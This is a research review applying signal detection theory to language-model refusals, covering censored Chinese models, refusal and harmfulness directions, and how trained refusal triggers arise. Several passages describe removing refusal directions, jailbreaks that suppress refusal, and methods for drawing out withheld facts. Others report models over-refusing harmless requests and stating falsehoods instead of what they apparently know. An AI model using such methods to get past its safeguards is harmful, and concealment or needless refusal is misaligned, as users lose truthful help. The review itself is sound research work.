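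$$d_a = \sqrt{\frac{2}{1+s^2}}\;\bigl[z(H) - s\,z(F)\bigr]$$

which is 1.26 at both thresholds in the example. A single pair of refusal rates contains no information about $s$.

Landy also describes models with no graded evidence, in which the observer is in either a "detect" or a "no-detect" state and sometimes guesses. A list of forbidden strings would work much like this. Suppose a filter catches 60% of sensitive questions and no harmless ones, and the language model behind it refuses a random 10% of the questions that get through. Together they refuse 64% of sensitive questions and 10% of harmless ones, which gives a $d'$ of 1.64. If the random refusals rise to 50%, the totals become 80% and 50%, and $d'$ falls to 0.84, although the filter still catches the same questions. When string matching could explain a refusal, $d'$ may therefore be a poor measure of how well the system discriminates.

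### System prompts and the refusal threshold

Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, used the equal-variance formulas to test how system prompts affect sensitivity and response bias. They wrote prompts in eight families, each with a different priority, such as answering directly, refusing unsafe requests, asking for clarification or relying on evidence. Each family had three levels of clarity. Vague prompts only named the priority, explicit ones also stated when it applied, and the most detailed ones added what to do in doubtful cases. Three wordings of each combination made 72 prompts. They gave 13 models the same requests under every prompt, and a separate language model classified each response without seeing the request or the prompt.

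Prompt family had a much larger effect on the criterion than on discriminability, $d'$. Partial eta squared was .286 for the criterion and .080 for $d'$. This measure of effect size divides the variation due to one factor by the sum of that variation and the unexplained variation. Prompts that prioritized refusing produced the lowest average criterion, 0.302, and those that prioritized answering produced the highest, 0.553. All 13 models had a lower criterion when the prompt prioritized refusing than when it prioritized answering.

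This effect is consistent but not huge. For a model with a $d'$ of 2.37, about the average in the study, switching from an answering prompt to a refusing one would raise refusals of unsafe requests from about 74% to 81%, and of safe requests from about 4% to 7%. Clearer prompts had a similar effect. The average criterion fell from 0.506 for vague prompts to 0.435 for explicit ones and 0.363 for the most detailed, while $d'$ stayed between 2.35 and 2.41. Differences between models were far larger than differences between prompts, with a partial eta squared above .9 for both $d'$ and the criterion.

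The ten open-weight models received 850 requests under each prompt, 600 of them unsafe. To save money, Gupta and Tanwisuth tested the three frontier models, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on only 28 to 30. The main result does not depend on these small samples. It was stronger among the ten open models alone (.360 for the criterion and .063 for $d'$), and it held when all 13 models were compared on the same 28 requests (.215 and .060). The individual frontier models' scores are much less reliable. Gemini's $d'$ of 4.08, the highest in the study, comes from a few unsafe requests repeated under many prompts.

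The unsafe and safe requests were also not closely matched. Of the 600 unsafe requests, 400 came from HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests with no safe counterparts, so the two classes probably differed in style and subject as well as in harm. The analysis counted clarifying questions and safe alternatives as non-refusals, even when the response withheld the dangerous part. The automatic classifier had trouble with such responses. When one person relabelled 105 responses from the frontier models, the classifier agreed on 18 of the 21 they labelled refusals, but on only 5 of the 27 they labelled safe help.

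### A blank picture and a forecast

Even an input with no content can move a model's refusal threshold. In *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) attached a plain white picture to requests that never mentioned one. They tested 17 open models that accept images on 1,319 harmless requests that sound risky and 655 harmful ones. Five of the models ran both with and without written reasoning, for a total of 22 settings. The picture clearly shifted the threshold in 17 settings, making the model stricter in ten and looser in seven.

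Results from a version of LLaVA show why testers need both harmful and harmless requests. Without the picture, the model refused 61.8% of the harmful requests and 20.9% of the harmless ones. With the picture, it refused 29.3% and 4.8%. Sensitivity, $d'$, was almost unchanged, at 1.11 without the picture and 1.12 with it, while the response criterion, $c$, rose from about 0.25 to 1.10. A tester who had used only the harmful requests might have concluded that the picture stopped the model from recognising about half of those it refused without the picture.

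Few of the other results were as clear. $d'$ did not clearly change in 11 of the 22 settings, fell in 8 and rose in 3. Photographs shifted the threshold about as much as the blank picture did, while meaningless filler text of the same length mostly had a smaller or opposite effect. A tester who asks the 1989 question through two interfaces should therefore also ask the harmless questions through both, because something as trivial as an attachment may explain the difference.

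Signal detection theory can also measure how well a model predicts its own refusals. In *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, Gondil (2026) asked four models whether they would refuse a request, then sent the same request in a new conversation. Here, a hit was a refusal that the model had predicted. Sensitivity ($d'$) was high, ranging from 2.40 for GPT-5.2 to 3.51 for Claude Sonnet 4. Llama 3.1 405B scored 3.29, but with a criterion of −0.86 it predicted far too many refusals, and only 80.0% of its predictions were correct. GPT-5.2 predicted correctly 88.9% of the time despite its lower sensitivity.

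The predictions were much less sensitive for requests that a model refused in some wordings and answered in others. Some of that drop is unavoidable, since nobody can reliably predict an outcome that varies. For requests that a model consistently refused or consistently answered, Gondil's results suggest that whatever distinguishes the two groups also affects the model's statements about itself, but not that the model knows the answers to the requests it refused.

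### How well the theory fits language models

All these studies of refusal use the equal-variance formulas, which may not suit language models. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, tested the formulas' assumptions with preregistered hypotheses. Three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters answered factual questions in 168,000 trials. The study treated a correct answer as the signal and the average log-probability that a model assigned to the words of its answer as the evidence. In all 42 conditions, the slope of the $z$-transformed ROC curve was below 1, so the evidence varied more for correct answers than for wrong ones. The slope was 0.52 for one instruction-tuned model at the lowest temperature.

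Confidence in a fact differs from a tendency to refuse, and these were small models. But a slope of about 0.5 produced the false drop in $d'$ from 1.5 to 1.0 in the example above, so the problem is large enough to matter. It may account for some of the small differences in $d'$ that Gupta and Tanwisuth found. Their answering prompts, which had the highest criterion, also had a higher $d'$ than the clarifying and evidence prompts, as expected if harmful requests varied more than safe ones. However, their clearer prompts lowered the criterion without lowering $d'$.

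Cacioli also tested whether temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words, shifts only the criterion and leaves sensitivity alone, as changing the rewards for each kind of answer should in people. Raising the temperature shifted the criterion but also increased the area under the ROC curve by 0.07 to 0.15. Temperature changes which answer the model writes, so the answer being judged changes along with the criterion. The larger area did not mean that the models knew more; one model's accuracy fell from 59.2% at the lowest temperature to 33.6% at the highest.

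In *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) measured the evidence independently of the model. They asked 44 open models whether it would be wise to use a tool in a given situation, such as a humidifier in a very dry room or a dangerously wet one. They used a fixed rule to score how much closer to normal the tool would bring the room, on a scale from −3 to +3. Under the theory, "Yes" answers should rise gradually along this scale. Instead, the models' "Yes" rates jumped between −1 and 0 and were flat on either side, and no model accepted a very helpful action reliably more often than a slightly helpful one. This pattern looks more like a two-state threshold model than graded evidence.

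Other results from the same study support the distinction between sensitivity and criterion. Adding a particular direction to a model's activations moved the criterion with no significant change in sensitivity. Training models to imitate their own altered copies had the same effect.

Three Qwen3.5 models and GLM-4-32B seemed reluctant to act partly because they preferred the word "No". Most of the reluctance disappeared once the researchers also asked questions for which "No" meant acting. The same preference could distort any test that asks a model to say yes or no about a sensitive subject.

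Dong and colleagues also point out that a criterion calculated from two classes of question depends on which questions are in each. A model that refuses 80% of questions about the 1989 crackdown might refuse 2% of questions about gardening and 40% of questions about protests in other countries. Compared against the gardening questions, its $d'$ is 2.90 and its $c$ is 0.61, so it seems discerning and rather lenient. If the foreign protests are the comparison instead, the same model has a $d'$ of 1.09 and a $c$ of −0.29, and seems undiscerning and strict. The second comparison is more informative about selective refusal, because almost any feature of the text distinguishes questions about the crackdown from questions about gardening.

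### Criterion shifts without a change of policy

*Signal detection measures cannot distinguish perceptual biases from response biases*, by Witt, Taylor and colleagues, shows that $c$ can change when only perception changes. Many researchers interpret $d'$ as what an observer perceives and $c$ as what the observer decides to do about it, and this result shows that their interpretation of $c$ is wrong. Witt, Taylor and colleagues simulated ten observers who judged whether lines of 5 or 7 cm were short or long. The lines had the tails of the Müller-Lyer illusion, which make a line look longer when they point outwards and shorter when they point inwards. In the simulation, the tails changed only the apparent length of the lines, by 13%, and the observers always answered "long" if a line seemed longer than 6 cm. The illusion changed $c$ but not $d'$.

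The criterion $c$ gives the threshold's position relative to the two distributions, so raising both distributions produces the same hits and false alarms as lowering the threshold by the same amount.

In the worked example, the change from 80% and 20% to 95.4% and 50% has two possible explanations. The new system prompt may have lowered the model's threshold by 0.84 standard deviations, or it may have made every question register as that much more dangerous. A prompt that warns of political risk could do either. Witt and colleagues allow an exception for experiments in which a manipulation moves only one of the two distributions. For example, if the no-signal trials contain no stimulus, an illusion can affect only the signal trials, so it changes $d'$. Refusal tests rarely meet this condition, because even a harmless question contains words that a model may treat as suspicious.

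In some cases, psychologists have found ways to tell whether a shift in criterion reflects a change in perception or only in how people respond. Michel's *The Old and New Criterion Problems* describes an experiment in which people judged line lengths either under the Müller-Lyer illusion or with unequal rewards for answering "short" and "long". The illusion and the rewards both changed the criterion. When people had to reproduce the line's length, only the illusion had an effect, which suggests that it alone had changed how long the lines looked. Other researchers used confidence ratings. After people had watched dots drift one way, they were biased towards seeing motion the other way and needed less evidence to feel confident about it. Telling people to favour one answer when in doubt changed their choices but not their confidence.

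A tester could adapt this to refusal by having the model rate each question's sensitivity in separate conversations under the same system prompt. If a new system prompt increases refusals but doesn't change the ratings, a lower threshold for refusing is the more likely explanation. If it increases both, the result is ambiguous, because the prompt may have biased both responses in the same way. Michel acknowledges the same limitation for confidence ratings.

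Language models also allow a test that human observers do not. In most of the settings that Zhang and colleagues tested, the picture came after the request. These models process their input from left to right, so the picture could not alter the activations at the words of the request, yet it still changed how often the models refused. Preventing later positions from using the picture removed some or all of this shift in four models, and the result was unclear in a fifth. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the picture acts on the final decision to refuse or answer. They are probably right about where the picture acts, but a model may still be assessing the request at those later positions, so the experiment does not rule out that the picture makes the request seem more or less harmful.

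### Refusals taken on their own

Some researchers studying unconscious perception ask participants after each trial whether they saw the stimulus, then keep only the trials with a "no" answer and treat them as trials without awareness. Schmidt (2015), in *Invisible Stimuli, Implicit Thresholds*, argues that such trials mean little on their own. A "not seen" response shows only that the evidence fell below the participant's threshold for saying "seen", and with a lower threshold the same evidence would have produced the opposite answer. If the stimulus is present and identical on every trial, researchers cannot separate sensitivity from bias.

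Asking a model the 1989 question a thousand times and counting the refusals is an experiment of this kind. Suppose the model refuses 600 times. If it also refuses 60% of matched harmless questions, $d'$ is 0, and if it refuses 1% of them, $d'$ is 2.58. The thousand repetitions give a precise refusal rate for the 1989 question, but $d'$ can't be calculated without the refusal rate for harmless questions.

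The argument also applies to a model that says "I do not know". The model may require a certain level of confidence before it answers, and some correct answers will fall just below that level. If a probe finds those answers in its activations, that does not show that the model is hiding them. The researcher needs to compare the probe with the model's responses on all the questions, as Eriksen's arithmetic requires, and also to measure how cautious the model is on subjects where it has no reason to hide what it knows.

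### Comparing answers with refusals

A $d'$ value measures only how well refusals separate the two classes of question used to compute it. If the classes are sensitive and harmless questions, a high value shows that refusals track sensitivity or something correlated with it, but not whether the model could answer any of the questions. Gupta and Tanwisuth note that their $d'$ does not even directly measure how well a model recognises harm, since a model might recognise a harmful request and comply anyway.

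Refusals provide evidence of answer knowledge only if the two classes differ in their answers and in as little else as possible. The tester also needs a way to compare what the refusals reveal with what the model says openly. In 1988, the psychologists Eyal Reingold and Philip Merikle proposed that direct and indirect measures being compared should use the same stimuli, the same scale and, as far as possible, the same task, with only the instructions different. They assumed that the direct measure is at least as sensitive as the indirect one to anything a person is aware of. Under this assumption, if the indirect measure is more sensitive, the difference must come from information outside awareness. The researcher therefore doesn't have to prove that direct sensitivity is exactly zero, which no finite experiment can do.

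With a language model, the contrast is between what it states and what it does not. A tester could write 100 true and 100 false statements about suppressed events, equally sensitive and similar in wording. In one set of conversations, the model must judge each statement true or false, which is the direct measure. In another, the tester asks it to expand each statement into an encyclopedia entry and counts refusals as the indirect measure. Two hypothetical models, A and B, refuse at the same rates but judge the statements differently.

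| Response | To true statements | To false statements | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing to write the entry (A and B) | 70% | 30% | 1.05 | 0 |
| Judging the statement true (A) | 60% | 40% | 0.51 | 0 |
| Judging the statement true (B) | 20% | 3% | 1.04 | 1.36 |

Model B's judgements separate true statements from false ones almost exactly as well as its refusals do, so the rule gives no reason to think that its refusals draw on further information. Model B denies 80% of the true statements because it has a high threshold for calling anything true, which makes it look more secretive than the other model.

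Model A's refusals distinguish true from false statements better than its judgements do, even though the model seems more open. By Reingold and Merikle's rule, the refusals reflect information related to the truth of the statements that the judgements do not. The evidence would still be weak, because with 100 statements of each kind, a 95% confidence interval for the difference of 0.54 runs from about 0.03 to 1.05.

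Some difficulties would remain even with a larger sample. Writing an encyclopedia entry differs from judging a statement in more than the instructions, so one task may bring out the same information better than the other. The model could also refuse the true statements more often because they resemble text it learned to refuse in training, without representing them as true.

The rule also assumes that people try to answer the direct question correctly. A model trained to repeat an official account may not, which would lower the $d'$ of its judgements even if it represents the truth accurately. Model A's result would then be evidence that it has information its judgements leave out, but trained repetition and deliberate concealment could produce the same numbers.

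## The case that selective refusal shows comprehension

The argument that selective refusal shows comprehension has four steps.

1. A model refuses items that have some property more often than items that lack it.
2. The two sets of items match in wording, length and difficulty, so these features cannot explain the difference.
3. Something in the system must therefore vary with the property.
4. The less the property depends on particular words, the more of an item's meaning the system must represent in order to track it.

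Step 3 follows from information theory. Let $P$ be the property, $Z$ the system's internal state and $R$ the decision to refuse. The property can affect the decision only through the internal state, so

$$I(P;R) \le I(P;Z)$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. If refusals carry information about the property, the internal state carries at least as much. When a separate filter produces the refusals, though, the state in question may be the filter's and not the language model's.

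This conclusion is well supported but claims little. The text of a question already determines whether it concerns 1989 or 1911, so any system that stores the text has that information, even if it doesn't interpret it. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) makes a similar point about activations, which have so many dimensions that a researcher with a small set of examples can easily find a direction that separates two concepts.

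The argument relies mostly on step 4. A list of forbidden strings could be used to separate the 1989 and 1911 questions, but criticising a policy and organising people against it can each be worded in too many ways to be distinguished by a short list.

If the argument succeeds, it shows that a model recognizes the topic. It would show that the model knows the answer only if refusals depended on whether the answer is true. Some evidence suggests that they depend on the subject instead. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) tests whether models assist with information operations, and it includes 50 true claims critical of China, such as that the Chinese military violently suppressed the 1989 protests. Models from two Chinese laboratories scored low on compliance partly because they also declined to help with these true claims. For ten of the 19 models tested, compliance was less than 10 percentage points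 lower on the China-critical claims than on harmless ones.

### Requests to organise and requests to express a view

Liu and colleagues report the finest distinction yet found in political refusals. In 2013, King, Pan and Roberts found that China's censors often tolerate criticism of the government but suppress posts that could bring people together for collective action. Liu and colleagues tested whether language models' refusals follow the same pattern.

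They wrote 216 requests for help with lawful, peaceful activity concerning 18 policies. Half asked for help organising other people, for instance in a petition, boycott or strike. The other half asked for help with a solitary task, such as researching and writing an opinion piece. Half of each group supported the government's policy and half opposed it, and every request came in a Chinese, a foreign and a fictional version. The requests were all about 55 words long. Four Chinese models (Doubao, DeepSeek, Qwen3.8 Max and Kimi K2.6) refused them at these rates:

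| Position on the policy | Expressing a view | Organising others |
|---|---|---|
| Supporting the government | 23.6% | 53.7% |
| Opposing the government | 41.7% | 65.7% |
| Both | 32.6% | 59.7% |

Organising raised refusals by 27.1 percentage points, and opposing the government raised them by 15.0. A model that reacted only to criticism should agree to organise a pro-government rally, but these models refused more than half of such requests. Organising also raised refusals by 29.2 points in Chinese, so the effect cannot depend on particular English words.

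However, the organising requests all used phrases such as "recruiting fellow residents", which the solitary ones lacked, so step 2 holds for length but not for vocabulary. To check whether such phrases were enough to cause refusals, Liu and colleagues added 12 apolitical requests, some to organise a community event, such as a charity book drive, and some to write a guide to one. Here organising raised refusals by only 8 points, or two more refusals in 24 requests. The extra effect in political requests, 18.8 points, is statistically significant across topics (p = 0.037) but not across the four models (p = 0.26). It may therefore not generalise to other models, and a reaction to the combination of "organise" and "government" could also produce it.

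The apolitical requests also help answer the earlier question of whether Chinese place names alone caused the 86.1% refusal rate for requests about China. The published regression implies that the four models refused 4 of the 48 apolitical requests, 16 of which were set in Chinese cities. Even if all four refusals were among those 16, the refusal rate for them would be only 25%. Fictional place names had little effect either. The models refused 28.5% of requests that used them and 24.0% of requests that used real foreign ones. When a user asked Kimi for help with a petition in a Canadian city, it gave a practical plan, but when the same request named Chinese cities, it declined and pointed to official channels.

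Organising raised refusals by 49 points in Doubao, 42 in Qwen and 19 in Kimi, but lowered them by 2 in DeepSeek. Some of the variation in such gaps comes from the refusal threshold. Doubao refused 98.6% of requests about China and 61.1% of foreign ones, while DeepSeek refused 90.3% and 11.1%. DeepSeek's gap is about twice as large, but its $d'$ is only somewhat higher, at 2.5 compared with 1.9.

Liu and colleagues then gave the four models the same requests in Chinese, but asked them only to classify whether each request involved mobilising people. DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi always complied. They correctly labelled 95.2% of the critical requests that involved no organising, and 99.8% of the organising requests. They classified every apolitical request correctly, so they were not calling anything political "mobilising".

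DeepSeek shows that a model can understand a distinction that its refusals don't reveal. It labelled all 187 comparable requests correctly under one phrasing of the task and 178 of 183 under another, although its refusals did not separate the two kinds of request at all. A model that can classify requests when asked may also still refuse them on some cruder basis. Qwen and Kimi both classified the requests well and refused selectively. Each may well use a single representation for both purposes, but this experiment can't confirm it.

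The three models also refused to help with 20.6% of the requests they had labelled non-mobilising. The rate was 35.1% for DeepSeek and 7.9% for Kimi. Liu and colleagues infer that the models refuse more than the censors' distinction requires, and that this is not because they can't draw the distinction. The percentages are provisional because they pair classifications made in Chinese with refusals made in English.

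Doubao sometimes refused even to classify requests. Of its 62 refusals, 61 concerned organising political activity in China, and none concerned the apolitical requests. Classifying a request gives no help with the activity, so the task itself does not explain these refusals. They depended on a combination of country, politics and organising, and no single one of those features could explain them.

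It is still unclear which property of the requests leads to refusal. Four American models showed the same pattern more weakly, refusing 22.9% of requests about China and none about other real countries, and 15.0% of organising requests but only 0.5% of the others. Chinese censorship rules are unlikely to explain these refusals. The American models may have been responding to the danger that a protester in China would face, and some of the Chinese models' refusals could have the same cause. Either way, the models would be recognising something about the topic.

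### A representation of harm apart from refusal

A classification task shows what a model can tell apart when asked. Researchers have to look at the model's activations to find out whether it represents the same thing when it refuses. Refusal rates cannot settle this because, as *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) explains, a prompt change that stops a model from refusing may have damaged its representation of harm, or may have left that representation intact and disrupted how the model later uses it.

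Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, compared activations at the last token of the user's instruction with those at the last token of the whole prompt, after the formatting markers that close the user's turn. They chose these two points because models often stopped refusing a harmful request when the closing markers were missing.

The researchers first located two clusters of activations, one for harmful instructions that the model refused and one for harmless instructions that it accepted, and then checked which cluster the model's mistakes were closer to. At the end of the instruction, harmful instructions that the model accepted were closer to the harmful cluster, and harmless instructions that it refused were closer to the harmless one. At the end of the prompt, the activations instead grouped by whether the model was about to refuse.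 The model thus seems to represent harm at one point and its response at another, and the two don't always match.

Zhao and colleagues also computed a harmfulness direction from the activations at the end of the instruction. Adding either this direction or the refusal direction to harmless requests made the models refuse them. To distinguish the two, the researchers devised a task that reversed the usual answers, so that a harmful request called for "Certainly" and a harmless one for "No". They told the model that a user wanted to make a cake and asked whether this could cause harm. The model normally answered "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed its answer to "Certainly", but adding the refusal direction did not.

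The result for the harmfulness direction is persuasive because the same direction produced a refusal in an ordinary conversation and an affirmative answer in the reversed task. A general push towards words like "sorry" and "no" would not do both. The result for the refusal direction is harder to interpret, because "No" was already the answer for a cake and is also a typical refusal word. In a bomb-making example from Zhao and colleagues' conference slides, the refusal direction changed "Certainly" to "No". They take this to mean that the direction triggers refusal words without changing how the model judges the request. They are probably right, but the answer alone could equally mean that the model had come to judge the bomb harmless.

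Better evidence that the representation of harm can persist comes from models whose refusals have changed for other reasons. Zhao and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model to accept harmful instructions had little effect on the harmfulness signal. Some jailbreaks, prompts designed to get past a model's refusals, reduced the refusal signal but left the harmfulness signal high. Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, tested 12 models, including versions with the refusal mechanism removed. A direction fitted to 100 harmful and 100 harmless examples ranked a random harmful request above a random harmless one about 98% of the time, and removing the refusal mechanism changed this by at most 0.3 percentage points.

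Some of the representation also forms before refusal training. Llorente-Saguer could separate harmful from harmless requests in base models, which have learned only to continue text. In *harmfulness directions in olmo*, directions taken from late in a model's initial training had a modest effect on the finished model, while directions taken after further training had a much stronger effect. Refusal training therefore seems to build on a distinction the model has already begun to learn from text, as we would expect if selective refusal depends on comprehension.

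It is less clear how separate the two directions are. Zhao and colleagues report a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 in Llama 2, but *HARC* (2026) found that in Llama-3.1-8B the directions were closely aligned in the middle layers and diverged most in the late ones. A low similarity is also weak evidence for two distinct concepts. Llorente-Saguer obtained two harm directions 73° apart, a cosine of about 0.3, from the same layer of the same models just by changing which tokens the activations came from. Zhao and colleagues also took their two directions from different tokens, which may explain some of the difference, so their steering results should count for more than the low similarity.

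*Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026) proposes a way to trace how information about harm leads to refusal. Each layer of a model has an attention module, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP, which processes each token separately. The method measures how much information about harm each module adds, and how much that addition strengthens the evidence for refusal. A module that added a lot of information about harm but little evidence for refusal would be detecting harm without determining the response.

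The harmfulness signal is closer to independent evidence of comprehension than the refusal direction is. Like the refusal direction, it can cause a refusal, but it is also present when the model complies, so it doesn't just measure the same decision again. It still supports only the claim that the model recognizes the topic.

### Correct answers from censored models

The best evidence that a model knows the answer comes from models that usually avoid or misrepresent a subject but occasionally get it right. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* reports that removing a direction for political sensitivity ended censorship in most of the models tested, which then gave accurate facts. It describes a model as detecting a concept, routing it to a learned policy, and generating a response based on that policy. The routing differed between developers.

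Casademunt and colleagues studied this kind of knowledge in the most detail. They had to infer what censored models knew from the models' answers. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) had known what their models learned, because for *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* they had trained the models to use specific knowledge without stating it.

The researchers began with 960 questions on 12 subjects, including Falun Gong, Tibet and the 1989 protests. Qwen3-32B answered each question five times, and another model graded the answers for accuracy. The researchers took 90 of the lowest-scoring questions for the main test and 10 for tuning their methods. They then asked GPT-4.1-mini, an uncensored model of similar ability, each question 20 times to establish what a correct answer should contain. They kept more than 1,500 facts that recurred at least three times and that a third model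 judged correct.

Under ordinary conditions, Qwen3-32B scored 42.8 out of 100 for honesty, a rating of how accurate and complete its answers were. The smaller Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking scored 17.2, and GPT-4.1-mini scored 94.0. Both Qwen models stated falsehoods more often than they openly refused. Qwen3-32B contradicted at least one of the facts in 36.6% of its responses and openly refused in 6.4%. The figures for Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking were 45.4% and 17.6%.

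Three methods worked especially well. In one, the researchers dropped the chat format and had the model continue a transcript in which an "Unbiased AI" corrects a censored one. In another, they placed 16 truthful answers to unrelated questions earlier in the conversation. In the third, they fine-tuned the models on examples of honesty unrelated to China. The table gives the percentage of facts that each model stated correctly more often than it contradicted, over ten responses to each question.

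| Model | Ordinary use | Transcript | 16 earlier answers | Honesty fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 68.8 | 85.1 | 85.9 | 77.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 26.5 | 60.9 | 49.7 | 73.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 26.1 | 86.7 | 92.0 | not tested |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 41.3 | 91.7 | 87.4 | not tested |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 39.5 | 80.5 | 67.2 | not tested |

GPT-4.1-mini reached 97.8%. None of the methods supplied information about the censored subjects, so Casademunt and colleagues argue that the additional facts must have come from the models themselves. The transcript method includes a hint that the official account is wrong, and it produces longer answers with room for more facts. But honesty fine-tuning includes no such hint, and it nearly tripled the figure for the smaller Qwen model.

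The models could also recognise many of their own falsehoods. When Casademunt and colleagues showed Qwen3-32B its own responses as if another model had written them, it flagged 80.9% of the untruthful ones and 8.3% of the truthful ones. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on the two kinds, was 86.3%, compared with 91.8% for GPT-4.1-mini. The smaller Qwen model flagged more of its untruthful responses (95.5%) but also more of its truthful ones (29.0%), for a balanced accuracy of 83.2%, compared with 96.3% for GPT-4.1-mini. The two Qwen models were equally sensitive, with a $d'$ of about 2.3, but the smaller one had a lower threshold for calling a response false.

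The framing made a large difference to the smaller model. When asked directly whether its last response contained inaccurate or biased statements, it said yes for 20.5% of the untruthful responses and 51.6% of the truthful ones. A tester who relied on these answers would have concluded that the model could not usefully tell the two apart.

Detecting a falsehood is weaker evidence of knowledge than stating the fact. Official accounts of Tibet or Xinjiang have a recognisable style, and a model might mark them as inaccurate because they sound like propaganda, without knowing what they leave out. The classifications are most convincing when the same model also produces the missing facts when tested with another method.

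Some responses showed that the model both recognized the topic and knew the answer. With the 16 earlier answers in place, Casademunt and colleagues asked DeepSeek-R1 about China's 2018 removal of presidential term limits. It wrote in its reasoning that the subject was politically sensitive, then recalled and presented the arguments on both sides. Given the transcript about Falun Gong, it went on to make up another example, this one about Taiwan, with a censored answer and an uncensored one. It had evidently learned which subjects are censored in China, although it could have learned this from articles about censorship.

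### What an occasional correct answer adds

If models refuse 95% of the time whether or not they know what happened in 1989, no number of refusals changes the odds that a model knows.

A model that knows the answer to a question is much more likely to give a specific correct answer than one that is guessing. One test question asks when Li Hongzhi, the founder of Falun Gong, left China and where he settled, and the reference answer is 1996 and the United States. If a model that does not know the answer guesses at random among 20 plausible years and ten plausible countries, it has a 1 in 200 chance of getting both right, about a 5% chance of doing so at least once in ten independent responses, and about a 0.1% chance of doing so at least twice. One success in ten is fairly good evidence of knowledge, and two are very strong evidence, even if the other eight responses are refusals or falsehoods.

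Some facts in the test are easier to guess. One is that videos of a 2019 incident in a Hong Kong metro station circulated widely on social media, which any model might guess from a general idea of such protests. The percentages in the table therefore include both remembered facts and plausible guesses, and names, dates and places should count for more than general descriptions.

How Casademunt and colleagues chose their questions also limits what the results show about refusal. Their grading gave a false answer a score near 0 and a refusal a score of 50, so choosing the questions with the lowest average scores left out those that the model always refused. They did this deliberately because they wanted questions that the model sometimes answered truthfully. They expected that removing the refusal direction would easily uncover answers to the excluded questions, but they did not test this.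 If a model always refuses a question such as the 1989 one, the case for hidden knowledge rests on analogy with neighbouring questions until someone obtains an answer.

The results do not show deliberate withholding either. Telling Qwen3-32B to be completely honest raised its score only from 42.8 to 52.3, while the 16 unrelated answers raised it to 66.1. Ordinary chat exchanges on random subjects also helped noticeably. Casademunt and colleagues suggest that some of their best methods work by impairing the model's ability to hide information, not by encouraging honesty. A trained habit that depends on the usual conversation format would produce much the same results.

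Refusing to help and concealing facts can also occur separately within one family of models. Casademunt and colleagues found that Kimi answered their questions about censored subjects largely honestly, with only some signs of censorship. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, Kimi K2.6 refused 84.7% of requests for help with political activity in China. These refusals were highly selective, but they were refusals to assist and do not show whether the model would tell a user what happened in 1989.

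## The case that selective refusal shows only a trained reaction

A sceptic can accept that something inside a model varies with what it refuses and still deny that the model understands what it is refusing. Developers teach refusal from examples, which rewards a model for linking refusal to any feature that the refused examples share and the answered ones lack. That feature may be the harm itself, but it may equally be a word such as "bomb", a sentence pattern or a remark about who is asking. Once such features separate the training examples well enough, the training does nothing more to make the model learn what the requests mean.

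The resulting refusals could look discerning. They would follow topics, because topics have characteristic vocabularies. They might even distinguish organising a boycott from writing an opinion piece, as most of the Chinese models did in the experiment by Liu and colleagues, because people describe the two in different words. A simple spam filter sorts mail similarly, by adding up many weak cues, and nobody credits it with understanding the messages. A long list of weighted words may capture distinctions that are too varied for a short list of forbidden ones.

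### How training creates a trigger

Researchers can create such triggers deliberately. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) fine-tuned four models that had only learned to continue text, using 1,024 ordinary instructions and 256 harmful requests. Most safety data answers harmful requests with a stock apology followed by an explanation of what is wrong. Kim and Kim trained one copy of Llama-3.1-8B on complete replies and another on the explanations alone. Both copies complied with 2% of the harmful requests in one test and no more than 6% in another. But the copy trained on complete replies also refused to explain how to blow up a balloon, and it complied with only 39% of a set of harmless questions that sound risky. The copy trained on explanations complied with 71% of them.

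The apology's meaning seems to matter less than its regularity. When Kim and Kim replaced the apology with "Thank you for asking!", compliance with the harmless questions was only 44%. A model can predict a fixed opening from a few telltale words, but it has to register that a request concerns counterfeiting to predict an explanation of why counterfeiting is illegal. Explanations that named the requested act raised compliance to 80%.

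In a further experiment, they trained a separate model for each of five words ("drug", "kill", "money", "steal" and "shoot"), adding the apology only where the harmful request contained that word. There were about 51 such examples per word. Each model complied with harmless questions containing its word 6 to 17 percentage points less often than the four models trained on the other words did. With 50 test questions per word, that is only three to eight questions, but the difference was in the same direction for all five words.

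Harmless requests can also trigger a trained refusal. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) removed only the harmful part of harmful training requests. For example, a request about breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents became one about opening it "legally and securely". An uncensored version of Llama 3 refused 3.6% of these harmless requests before fine-tuning on refusals and 71.4% afterwards. Light paraphrasing barely changed the rate (70.6%), but it fell to 45.4% when the rewording also dropped details such as the filing cabinet. The refusals therefore didn't require the exact wording of the training examples, but they still depended partly on their details.

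The high starting rate is less informative than the fall, because this kind of fine-tuning can make a model refuse almost anything. In one comparison, the same Llama model refused 96% of school maths problems after training with general-purpose instructions as the harmless examples. It refused 1% when Xue and colleagues instead used 248 harmless examples built from the triggers. The distinctions a model learns evidently depend on the contrasts in its training.

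Released models also react to single words. Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026), in *Which Words a Model Fears*, collected harmless requests that each of eight models tended to refuse, and replaced one word in each request with a synonym. This lowered the refusal rate by 3 to 28 percentage points, depending on the model, while replacing an unimportant word changed it by at most 2. They also added words to the end of harmless requests that Qwen3.5-4B almost never refused. Sexual terms, slurs and similar words raised the refusal rate by 37 points more than neutral words of the same length.

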